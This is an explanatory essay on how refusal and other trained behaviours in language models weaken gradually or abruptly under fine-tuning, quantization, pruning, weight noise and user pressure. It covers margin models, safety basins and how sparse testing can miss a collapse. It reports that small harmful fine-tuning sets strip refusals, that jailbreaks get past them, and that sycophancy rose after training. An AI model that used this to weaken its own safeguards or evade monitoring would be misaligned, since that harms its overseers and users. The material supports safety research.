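# Gradual and abrupt loss of trained behaviour in AI models, and what each means for monitoring

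## What it means for a trained behaviour to fade or collapse

Training shapes how an AI model behaves as well as what it knows. A chatbot may decline to write a phishing email, for example, because its developers trained it to. Later changes to the model, or to the text it receives, can weaken or remove that behaviour. The loss is gradual if the model refuses a little less often with each further change, and abrupt if it keeps refusing through most of the change and then stops almost all at once. The difference affects how often the people who run the model need to test it and how much warning a test can give them.

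### Where the behaviour comes from

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but no settled policy on what to help with. That policy comes from post-training, which usually has three stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes them for OLMo, a family of models with openly documented training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good responses to sample prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses to shift the model towards the chosen ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose answers a fixed rule can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

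*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a training mix with only about 5% refusal examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the whole OLMo 3 recipe, which has 2.1 million supervised examples followed by 150,000 preference pairs.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, followed a small OLMo 3 model through the stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, which fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 3.9%. The difference between 3.0% and 3.9% could be noise, but on a second prompt set the unsafe rate rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% in the final model. The developers' own later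 training therefore probably weakened the model's refusals before anyone else modified it.

A *trained disposition* is a stable tendency that a model acquires through training, such as refusal. Training can also produce dispositions that developers do not want. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after DPO. Refusal is a good running example because it is easy to provoke and the outcome is nearly binary.

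### How researchers measure refusal

A refusal test needs a set of harmful prompts and a judge to decide whether each response counts as a refusal. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. The *refusal rate* is the share of the prompts that the model refuses, and the *attack success rate* is the share that it answers. If one judge classifies every response as either a refusal or an answer, the two rates add up to 100%.

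Phrase-matching judges need little compute but are crude. The one in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and is not a block or error message from the provider. *REFLECTOR* (2026) points out that a phrase list may well miss a refusal such as "I think it's illegal to do so". Phrase matching makes the opposite error when a model apologizes and then helps anyway, because it counts the response as a refusal.

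Language models tend to judge refusals more accurately than phrase matching does. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its mistakes were safe responses that it marked as compliance. A steady bias like that shifts a whole series of measurements up or down without changing its shape much. Phrase matching is riskier for studying gradual and abrupt loss, because a mere change in how the model words its refusals can look like a collapse.

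The measured unsafe rate also depends on the model's settings. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with their step-by-step "thinking" mode off and on, without changing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the unsafe rate was 31.7% with thinking off and 40.8% with it on. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if both are valid estimates of quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that many published comparisons do not meet this condition. A researcher tracing how refusal declines therefore has to keep the prompts, the judge and the settings the same throughout.

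Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them when testers reached it through the programming interface with no standing instructions, and to 99.53% in the consumer app, where standing instructions include safety guidance. Anthropic also tested sensitive but legitimate requests and found refusal rates of 0% and 0.34%. Without that second test, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A "harmless response" is slightly different from a refusal, because Anthropic's graders marked down some replies that declined the explicit request but then gave related operational detail. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise note that researchers increasingly question treating refusal as equivalent to safety.

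### Four things that disturb it

The *dose* is the amount of a disturbance, and each kind of disturbance has its own unit.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specific dataset, as when a bank adapts a general model to its own paperwork. The dose is the number of training steps or examples. Even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attack success rates rose in two models after fine-tuning on school maths problems, sentiment labels and code. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model to refuse with stock phrases. When they fine-tuned it further, its rate of harmful responses rose from about 24% to 87%. They think stock refusals are an isolated habit, quick to learn and easy to overwrite. In a related experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal within roughly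 100 steps, about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence. Training on more natural, request-specific refusals helped, but the same Mistral model's harmful response rate still rose from 11% to 70%.

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but adds rounding error. The dose is the number of bits removed. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that refused to write a phishing template at 16 bits but wrote one at 4. This is a single case, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites evidence that compression sometimes strengthens refusal. Operators often fine-tune a model and then quantize it for deployment, so one model may receive both doses.

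Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers, usually to make a model smaller or faster. The dose is the share removed.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained or tested on. The model itself does not change. The size of a shift is harder to measure than the length of a conversation, which can be counted in turns, because unfamiliarity has no natural unit. Even tiny shifts can matter. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that two older GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of the time overall, but for about a third of the prompts they normally refused, at least one small rewording with the same meaning got past the refusal.

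### Telling gradual from abrupt

Plotting the strength of a behaviour against the dose gives a *response curve*. The *transition width* is the range of doses over which the loss goes from 10% to 90% of its full extent:

width = (dose at which 90% of the loss has happened) − (dose at which 10% of it has happened)

A transition is abrupt if it is narrow and gradual if it is wide. Width is measured in units of dose, so a transition is narrow only relative to something else, such as the length of the training run or the gap between two tests. A curve that rises before it falls, as may happen with quantization, needs more than one number to describe it.

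A hypothetical model refuses 98% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 8% after 2,900 steps. The transition covers the middle 80% of this 90-point drop, from the dose where the refusal rate is 89% to the dose where it is 17%. Tests at 0, 1,450 and 2,900 steps give rates of 98%, 53% and 8%. These lie on a straight line, which suggests a steady decline with a transition width of 2,320 steps.

Now suppose they test it every 100 steps, at thirty doses. Most of the readings are dull, but the ones in the middle are not:

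| Fine-tuning steps | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% |
| 1,200 | 97% |
| 1,300 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 74% |
| 1,500 | 32% |
| 1,600 | 12% |
| 1,700 | 9% |
| 2,900 | 8% |

The real width is about 220 steps, less than a tenth of the first estimate. The middle test had happened to land halfway down a cliff. Had it come at 1,000 steps instead, it would have read 98%, and the three points would have fitted a cliff and a long slope equally well. (Each point also needs enough test prompts behind it, or noise will blur the edges.)

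*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* says that quantization shifts a model's boundaries gradually, while pruning makes its safety collapse. That may be right, but the paper tests pruning only at 10% and 20%, and quantization only by comparing 16 bits with 4. These are too few points to show whether either change is gradual or abrupt.

The choice of dose axis can also make a gradual loss look abrupt. In ordinary uniform quantization, the rounding step doubles with each bit removed. If refusal declined in proportion to the rounding step, a plot against the step would show a straight line, while a plot of the same decline against bits removed would show about half of the total loss coming with the last bit removed.

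The measure matters for a similar reason. Many tests convert a continuous score into pass or fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a score changes smoothly but the test reports only whether it is above a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses it. The distance between a model's internal score and such a threshold, called its margin, explains a good deal about sudden loss. Researchers have debated this effect at length for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues, who rescored arithmetic tasks with partial credit for nearly correct answers and found smooth improvement where all-or-nothing scoring had shown a jump.

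Partial credit does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted continuous measures, including the probability a model gives to the correct answer, against the model's error in pretraining and still found a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some sudden changes and not others. This evidence concerns abilities gained, and losses could behave differently, but a scoring threshold can make a gradual change look sudden in either direction. The claim that "refusal collapses abruptly" is therefore incomplete without the dose, the measure and the spacing of the tests.

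### Speed, warning and recovery

How fast a behaviour disappears is a separate question from whether there are warning signs and whether the behaviour can be recovered. An abrupt loss can have warning signs and can be reversible, though people often assume otherwise.

An *early warning* is an alarm raised before a failure begins, and *detection* is an alarm raised once it has begun. In the invented example, an operator who notices the refusal rate slipping to 94% at 1,300 steps has detected the loss. An early warning would have to come from another signal that changed while the refusal rate was still flat.

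Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for decades for signals that a system is about to shift abruptly. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. But Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, found that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down first, and that slowing down can also occur when no shift follows. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows mathematically that in systems with several interacting variables, the signs may emerge only very close to the tipping point, even when the tipping mechanism is unchanged. Whether a language model under fine-tuning resembles these systems is an open question.

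*Hysteresis* means that undoing the cause of a change does not bring the behaviour back along the same path. A standard example is a magnet, which stays magnetized after the field that magnetized it is switched off. Abrupt change does not imply hysteresis, and *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) lists reversible tipping points as one type.

Language models can regain lost refusal with little additional training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 50 safety examples were enough to restore it after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", with no change to the weights, cut the attack success rate from 85.70% to 34.85% in one fine-tuned Llama model and from 59.60% to 2.12% in another. Much of what refusal depends on must therefore have survived the fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the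 loss was reversible, but weaker evidence about hysteresis, because adding 50 safety examples is a new intervention rather than a reduction in the original dose. Whether refusal can return matters little in practice for quantization and pruning, because an operator who has kept the original file can reload it. It matters more in conversation, where refusal may or may not return after a user wears it down over twenty turns and then stops pushing.

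### What this means for someone running a model

Suppose the operator of the invented model tests it every 500 steps. If the decline really were a straight line, the first three readings would be 98%, 82% and 67%. The operator could see the trend by the second test, decide how much loss is acceptable and stop training before the loss exceeds that limit. A gradual loss can still do harm if nobody has set a limit, but each test result gives some indication of what the next will be.

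With the narrow transition, the readings at 0, 500 and 1,000 steps are all 98%. The operator sees no sign of trouble and might even start testing less often. The next reading, at 1,500 steps, is 32%, and by then the model is answering about two in three harmful requests. This example is invented, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges a version of the problem, listing among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

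## How a smooth internal change can produce a sudden change in behaviour

A language model scores every word fragment it could write next and then picks one of the highest scorers. A refusal begins with a choice like this. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, point to earlier findings that safety training acts mostly on the first few fragments of a reply. It is therefore a reasonable simplification to treat each refusal as a single decision with a single margin:

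m = (score for starting to refuse) − (score for starting to comply)

Let m be the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying. If the model always takes the higher-scoring option, it refuses when m is positive and complies when m is negative. It gives the same refusal whether m is 4 or 0.4, so further training or rounding can reduce m for a long time before anyone reading the replies sees a difference.

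### When every margin falls together

Suppose that fine-tuning lowers every margin by the same amount, d. The model now refuses a prompt only if the original margin was above d, so the share of harmful prompts it answers equals the share of margins below d. For margins that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ (their spread), that share is

share answered = Φ((d − μ) / τ)

Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It is 50% at x = 0, about 2% at x = −2 and about 98% at x = 2.

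Two hypothetical models both start with a mean margin of 4, but the margins have a spread of 0.25 in one model and 2 in the other.

| Push d | Mean margin, both models | Answered, spread 0.25 | Answered, spread 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | 98% | 60% |
| 6 | −2 | 100% | 84% |

The mean margin falls identically in the two models, in a straight line. The bunched model nevertheless goes from almost complete refusal to almost complete compliance between d = 3.5 and d = 4.5, while the other loses 20 points over the same stretch. (The model with the wide spread answers 2% of the prompts before anything happens to it, because a few of its margins start below zero.)

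For a bell curve, the transition width is about 2.56 times the spread, which gives 0.64 units of d for the bunched model and about 5 for the other. In training steps, the width also depends on how quickly the push grows. If the bunched model's margins fell by 4 over the first 1,450 steps, the transition would take about 230 steps, close to the length of the cliff in the previous section's invented fine-tuning run. If the margins fell twice as fast, the transition would take half as many steps.

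At d = 2 the bunched model has lost half of its mean margin but still refuses everything, so a perfect refusal rate doesn't indicate how much margin is left. The model with the wide spread is less reliable from the start, but its occasional failures show roughly how large its remaining margin is.

Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why compression makes some models lose refusal abruptly and others gradually. On their account, models whose refusal depends on a few concentrated features have refusal margins of similar size, so they lose them together, whereas models that spread refusal across many layers lose it gradually.

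### Why random noise flips at most half

Rounding a model's weights does not obviously push all margins the same way. It moves each weight slightly up or down, and the effects on any one margin partly cancel. A simple description adds a random amount to each margin, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. A refusal with margin m flips only if the random amount is below −m, and for bell-shaped noise the chance of that is

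flip chance = Φ(−m / s)

With a margin of 4, noise of scale 1 flips about 0.003% of decisions, noise of scale 2 flips about 2%, and noise of scale 4 flips about 16%.

To get a rate for a whole test set, Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, averages this chance over the prompts:

R = ∫ ρ(m) Φ(−m / s) dm

where ρ(m) describes how common each margin is. If the margins also follow a bell curve, the integral simplifies to Φ(−μ / √(τ² + s²)). Applied to the two models above, with no push at all, it gives:

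| Noise scale s | Answered, spread 0.25 | Answered, spread 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 2 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 16% | 19% |
| 8 | 31% | 31% |
| 100 | 48% | 48% |

Both columns approach 50% and never pass it. Symmetric noise points towards compliance half the time, and it can flip a refusal only when it does so and is large enough. The 50% limit holds for every prompt, and therefore for any average over prompts.

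The limit holds only if the noise is symmetric and the decision has two options. A mean of zero is not enough, because the noise could still usually lower margins a little and occasionally raise them a lot. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found that a crude form of 4-bit rounding changed 76% of the decisions of a model choosing among as many as twelve options. Noise could produce a figure like that without any systematic push. But refusing or complying is close to a two-way choice, so when a model loses far more than half of its refusals, as Gemma-2 did when Xu and colleagues removed one more bit from its working memory (0.8% to 91.8%), something has probably pushed its margins towards compliance.

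Adding noise to a push also makes the resulting drop more gradual, although one might expect a noisier disturbance to cause a more violent collapse. The transition width becomes about 2.56 × √(τ² + s²), so noise of scale 1 would make the bunched model's transition roughly four times as wide.

### Whether real decisions flip where margins are small

When a model is compressed, the decisions that change are mostly those that were already close. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressed language models changed their answers more often when the top two options had similar probabilities. Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. Rounding to 6 bits changed 5.3% of all decisions but 24.5% of those near a boundary, and accuracy fell by only 0.0029. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), between 86% and 100%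 of the changed answers, depending on the compression method, were on the 16.3% of questions where the original model was less than 70% confident.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports flip rates near zero margin for two models that fill in several words at once. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the limit of one half. The bell-curve formula's predictions differed from the observed flip rates by 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points on average. This slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because the noise scale was estimated from the same flips.

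In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) ran a harder test on reward models, which score candidate answers to decide which one a system returns or learns from. They took the noise scale from the change in scores after 4-bit rounding, without fitting it to the flips, which are the comparisons where rounding changed the model's choice. In all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had an original margin (the difference between the two candidates' scores) of less than twice the noise scale. Under one common method, the share of all comparisons below that threshold fell from 24.9% in the smallest model of a family, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 7.0% in the largest, with 8 billion. This is a good explanation of why the smaller models changed their decisions more often.

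Ordinary benchmark scores can stay almost the same when individual decisions change. One of the reward models scored 88.41% before rounding and 88.38% after, although about 4% of its decisions had changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

The noise formula was less accurate at predicting how many decisions would flip. It predicted too many in all 30 combinations, typically by 20–45%. For the smallest model under one method, it predicted that 5.23% would flip, and 3.80% did. Shewale and colleagues leave the gap unexplained. A likely contributor is that the changes in margin have heavier tails than a bell curve, so a few large errors inflate the noise scale while most decisions experience less noise than the formula assumes. Heavy tails would also fit the results for general chat models tested as judges. The formula predicted too few flips in two of those six cases, in one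 of them by a lot (23.6% predicted, 37.6% observed), because some decisions flipped at three to five times the noise scale. But heavy tails cannot fully explain the gap, because the excess predictions fell mostly on decisions that were originally correct, which flipped less often than their margins implied.

These errors matter if someone wants to use the noise formula for forecasting. On new problems from the same benchmark, counting flips in a sample of 200 problems gave an average error of 0.99 points, against 2.35 for the formula. The formula was more accurate on a set of deliberately misleading answers, where it was off by 0.59 points, while the flip rate carried over from the benchmark was off by 3.40.

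Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. Across these copies, the share of next-word choices that changed was close to the average amount of probability that had moved between options, with a median ratio of 1.05. The margin between the top two options varies widely in ordinary text, so the number of changed choices grows roughly in proportion to the disturbance. A sudden change is more likely in a behaviour whose margins are similar, and an average over all text could easily hide it.

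### Why one behaviour can hold while another weakens

The margin account also predicts that the same noise can leave one behaviour unchanged and weaken another. Ferrara tested this on versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model stored at 16 to 1.13 bits per weight. The refusal rate for plainly harmful requests stayed between 97.7% and 98.4% as precision fell.

Bias in open-ended answers followed a different pattern, but how different depended on the judge. As precision fell from 5.24 bits to 2.79 and then 1.13, a small judge from the same model family found stereotypes in 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8% of answers. A judge from another company found them in 23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6%, a high but nearly flat rate. Ferrara calls the worsening provisional. On a second set of prompts, both judges found more stereotypes when precision fell from 5.24 bits to 2.79. The rate rose from 3.5% to 21.9% for the first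 judge and from 13.5% to 23.0% for the second.

Ferrara's explanation is that safety training gives refusal wide margins by reinforcing it directly, whereas nobody specifically trained the model not to volunteer stereotypes. I expect something similar is true of many behaviours that developers never targeted. But the only evidence for it here is the behaviour rates, and Ferrara notes that three points cannot confirm the predicted curve. The one-bit version is also a specially built model, so a formula for plain rounding may not apply to it.

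*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) predicts that compression should mostly amplify mistakes the model made before, because a small disturbance promotes the option that was already a close second. In tests of models that call software tools, only 0.18% of the failures after compression were new kinds. The paper suggests using a model's original failure rate as a rough guide to its sensitivity. That could work for models with widely spread margins. If the margins are bunched together, the guide would be badly misleading, because the original failure rate is zero even when the model is close to failing.

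### Shrinking margins and shifting them

Neither a uniform push nor pure noise describes compression fully. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, proposed a straight line that combines them:

new margin ≈ c × old margin + b, plus noise

According to Khan and Tiwari, Wu and colleagues found that c is usually below one, meaning quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion, and that the fit predicts flip rates for 16 language models.

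Shrinking the margin does not by itself change the model's behaviour. If c = 0.5, a margin of 4 becomes 2 and the model still refuses. But noise now has the effect that noise twice as large had before. The term b is a systematic shift in the margin. If it is negative and large enough, the model can lose more than half of its refusals.

Khan and Tiwari tested the line on a small model that chooses between listed options. They found hardly any shrinkage, with c staying between 0.95 and 1.01, but b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. Some of this downward push is automatic when there are several options, because noise will usually lift one rival more than the rest. The line still predicted the flip rates of items left out of the fit to within 1.3 points. It failed for layer removal, which changes scores less uniformly.

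Shewale and colleagues did find shrinkage under a coarse rounding method, with c as low as 0.62 in their smallest model. But adding c and b to the noise formula improved predictions for unseen comparisons in only 17 of 30 combinations, little better than chance. The general idea of a margin that moves and gets noisier has held up well. How the margin moves seems to depend on the model and the method, so I would not apply values fitted on one system to another.

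*HiFA4* (2026) shows that margins can shrink before any answers change. It compared margins only on questions that a model answered correctly both before and after a switch to 4-bit precision in its attention calculations, which relate each word to earlier ones. The margins still moved noticeably towards zero.

User pressure fits the account less well. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven leading models, with and without a scripted line of pushback. Flips were several times as common near a model's decision boundary, but about half of the flips in the most affected cases came from items on which the model had been certain. A user's argument can change what the model is deciding about, in which case the model can flip even without a small margin.

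### Scoring that makes a curve look sharper

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), the source of the rescored arithmetic tasks mentioned earlier, also explains why all-or-nothing scoring produces jumps. Suppose a model gets each character of an answer right with probability p, independently, and the test gives credit only if all L characters are right. Its expected score is then p to the power L. For a ten-character answer, a smooth rise in p from 80% to 99% would raise the score from 11% to 90%.

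The same multiplication can exaggerate a loss. Suppose a safety test counts a conversation as safe only if the model refuses in all 20 turns:

| Refusal rate per turn | Conversations with no failure |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

A nine-point drop in the refusal rate per turn has become a seventy-point drop in the share of conversations that stay safe. Turns in real conversations are not independent, so the exact figures would differ.

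This effect is separate from the bunching of margins. Scoring each reply as refused or answered makes the result for each prompt change in a single step, but the average over prompts with widely spread margins still changes smoothly, as in the model with a spread of 2. The average drops suddenly only if the steps happen at nearly the same dose or the test requires many successes together.

Critics of the 2023 argument pointed to jumps that remain under a continuous measure, including the threshold in pretraining error from the 2024 work described earlier. A similar jump can occur when behaviour is lost. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues examined the inner workings of quantized models and found two kinds of failure. In the milder kind, typical of 4-bit models, the model's patterns of computation stay intact, but errors accumulate in the information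 passing through them. At 2 bits, the computation can break down. Changing the scoring method would not make that breakdown look gradual, and a margin model fitted at 4 bits would predict it poorly.

### The axis can do it too

With b bits over a range from −A to A, the rounding step is 2A / 2ᵇ, so each bit removed doubles it. While the noise in each margin is small, it roughly doubles too, so going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the noise by about 16.

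Suppose that the bunched model has a noise scale of 1 at 5 bits. It answers almost no harmful prompts from 8 bits down to 5, then 2%, 16% and 31% of them at 4, 3 and 2 bits. On a plot against bits, it looks as though something broke at around 4 bits. When the same results are plotted against the noise scale, everything from 8 bits to 5 fits into the first eighth of the axis, and the curve rises ever more slowly beyond a scale of about 3.

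Under Ferrara's formula, a behaviour with twice the margin can tolerate one bit fewer at the same flip rate. The formula also implies that small errors in the number of bits per weight matter. Ferrara measured two models labelled "4-bit" and "2-bit" and found that they averaged 5.24 and 2.79 bits per weight, because their makers keep some parts at higher precision. Plotting behaviour against the labelled bit counts would therefore put the drop in the wrong place.

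An operator choosing between a 4-bit and a 3-bit model should still look at the plot against bits, because those are the available choices. But the plot's shape does not show that the model contains a breaking point. Plots against fine-tuning steps have a milder version of this problem, because developers often make the updates smaller during a run, so later steps move the weights less.

### When an all-or-nothing measure is the right one

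A sharp curve can still reflect a real change in behaviour, even when the internal change behind it is smooth. An AI agent either transfers the money or does not, and the victim's loss is the same even if the model nearly refused. If the concern is how often a harmful act happens, a measure that jumps when the acts begin is appropriate. Replacing it with an average margin would smooth the plot without making the deployment any safer.

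Some harms vary in severity. Ferrara had a judge rate 48 of the one-bit model's apparent stereotypes from 0 to 4. Ten scored 0, 33 scored at least 2 and none scored 4, so a yes-or-no count had mixed false alarms with real generalizations.

The count also has to measure an outcome that matters. Shewale and colleagues used the original and rounded versions of one reward model to choose from the same 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. The two versions picked different candidates for 50.3% of the problems, but the final answer differed for only 4.5%. Counting changed selections would make the effect of rounding look about eleven times as large as counting changed answers would.

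At d = 2, a count of the bunched model's harmful replies would correctly show no harm so far. An operator deciding whether to continue fine-tuning would also need to know that the mean margin had fallen from 4 to 2.

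## Adding random noise to the weights

Random noise is the simplest disturbance to study because it favours no behaviour, whereas fine-tuning moves a model's weights towards a goal. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, used noise to measure how far the weights of a safety-trained model can move before it stops refusing. Refusal held steady for some distance and then fell steeply. They called the region of steady refusal the "safety basin".

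### Mapping the basin

Peng and colleagues drew a random direction, which has one number for every weight in the model, and moved the weights along it:

new weights = original weights + α × direction

The researchers scaled each random direction so that in every layer it was as large as the layer's own weights. Setting α = 0.1, for example, changed each layer's weights by a tenth of their size. They took 20 steps along each direction, with α running from −0.5 to 0.5, so neighbouring tests were about 0.05 apart. At each step the model answered 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench set, and a program searched the replies for refusal phrases.

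Peng and colleagues found a basin in all four open models they tested (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters). Near the original weights, the attack success rate stayed roughly constant. Further out it rose so steeply that they compare the curve to a step, although they tested points 0.05 apart, so the steepness between neighbouring points is unknown. The basins differed in width and in the attack success rate inside them. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version. The shape was similar when a language model judged the replies, and on a second set of prompts covering 11 kinds of prohibited use.

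Every prompt meets the same altered weights, so a single random direction can push all the margins the same way. Attack success well above 50% is therefore consistent with the earlier result that symmetric noise flips at most half of two-way decisions. The sample replies from Llama 2 show how much the sign of α can matter. At α = −0.25 the model solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly and also wrote a fluent guide to creating computer viruses. At α = +0.25 it refused to write the guide, but replied that the arithmetic problem was unclear.

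At α = ±0.5 the replies were gibberish. A search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a successful attack, so the outer part of the curve partly reflects incoherent output. Gibberish does not explain the drop itself, since Llama 2 stayed fluent up to about α = 0.4 and had stopped refusing well before that.

Noise can also restore a refusal. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) known to work on Llama 2. Four succeeded on the original weights, but some slightly altered copies of the model resisted much better. Attackers had tuned these prompts to the original model, so a small change to the weights could stop them from working.

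### Turning the basin into a score

Peng and colleagues wanted a number that would predict how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning, without knowing the fine-tuning data in advance. Their score, VISAGE, is the average safety margin over the sampled region:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate at α), for α between −0.5 and 0.5

This "margin" is a percentage for the whole test set, unlike the margin of a single decision. The score is an average over three random directions, which gave nearly the same result as eight. Llama 3 scored 90.4 with a safety-minded standing instruction. Llama 2 scored 85.3, Mistral 82.0 and Vicuna 77.4 with their default instructions. On the original weights, all four had looked about equally safe, with attack success rates of 0.2% to 2.5% on all 520 AdvBench prompts.

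The formula leaves out any point where the attack success rate is 100%, so a model that jumps from 0% to 100% at α = 0.1 would score 100. A model that makes the same jump at α = 0.4 would also score 100, although its basin is four times as wide. VISAGE therefore mostly measures depth, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, and they suggest measuring width separately in future work. The score also depends on the standing instructions. Removing them from an older Mistral model, with its weights unchanged, cut its score from 74.1 to 20.8.

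To test the score, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna on small sets of harmful examples, going through each set five times. These are the attack success rates on the 520 prompts:

| Harmful examples | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Llama 2, which had the higher VISAGE score, was safer at every dose, as predicted. This is weak evidence for the score because the comparison covers only two models, their safety differed by at most four percentage points after fine-tuning, and Llama 2 was also safer beforehand. The paper also reports Vicuna's VISAGE score inconsistently, as 73.3 in the table of fine-tuning results and 77.4 in another table. That difference is larger than the gap between Llama 2's and Mistral's scores.

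The experiment also cannot show whether the loss was gradual or abrupt. Ten examples caused about 90% of the total rise in both models, so nearly all of the change falls between the first two rows of the table.

Adding safe examples prevented the loss. After training on a mixture of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, attack success was 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. Peng and colleagues plotted the weights' paths and found that Llama 2 left the basin over five passes of training on harmful data alone, but stayed inside when trained on the mixture.

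A later comparison gave evidence against using VISAGE to rank models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples. Qwen 2.5 started with a higher VISAGE score than Llama 3.1 (78.5 against 67.7), but attacks on it succeeded more often after fine-tuning (12.7% against 9.8%). The two scores may not be comparable, because Bach and colleagues set the range of noise separately for each model. Within each model, a lower score after fine-tuning went with a higher attack success rate, whichever way they selected the training examples. An operator could therefore use VISAGE to compare versions of one model, though this would take a lot of computation, as Bach and colleagues sampled 100 random directions for each score.

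### Do skills have basins too?

Peng and colleagues thought the basin was specific to safety. They gave Llama 2 exam questions in abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy while moving its weights in one random direction. The scores changed gradually and unevenly, rather than staying flat and then dropping sharply. The algebra score was highest at α = 0.2 rather than at the original weights.

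Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for general knowledge, maths and coding as well as safety. They tested newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral. Coding had a narrower basin than general knowledge in Llama and Qwen. Their raw results for Qwen 2.5 show its coding score falling as the noise grows:

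| Noise scale | Coding score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The score is nearly flat at low noise and ends in complete failure, so "basin" is a fair description. But the basin has sloping sides. The share of the score lost rises from 10% to 90% between noise scales of about 0.0031 and 0.0056, which is nearly half of the distance from the original weights to the 90% point.

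Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. They say Peng and colleagues scored the exams from the probabilities the model assigned to text, which change smoothly, but scored refusal from the replies the model wrote. Chen and colleagues scored written answers as right or wrong for every skill. When they switched to a probability-based score for Qwen 2.5, its curve became smooth too.

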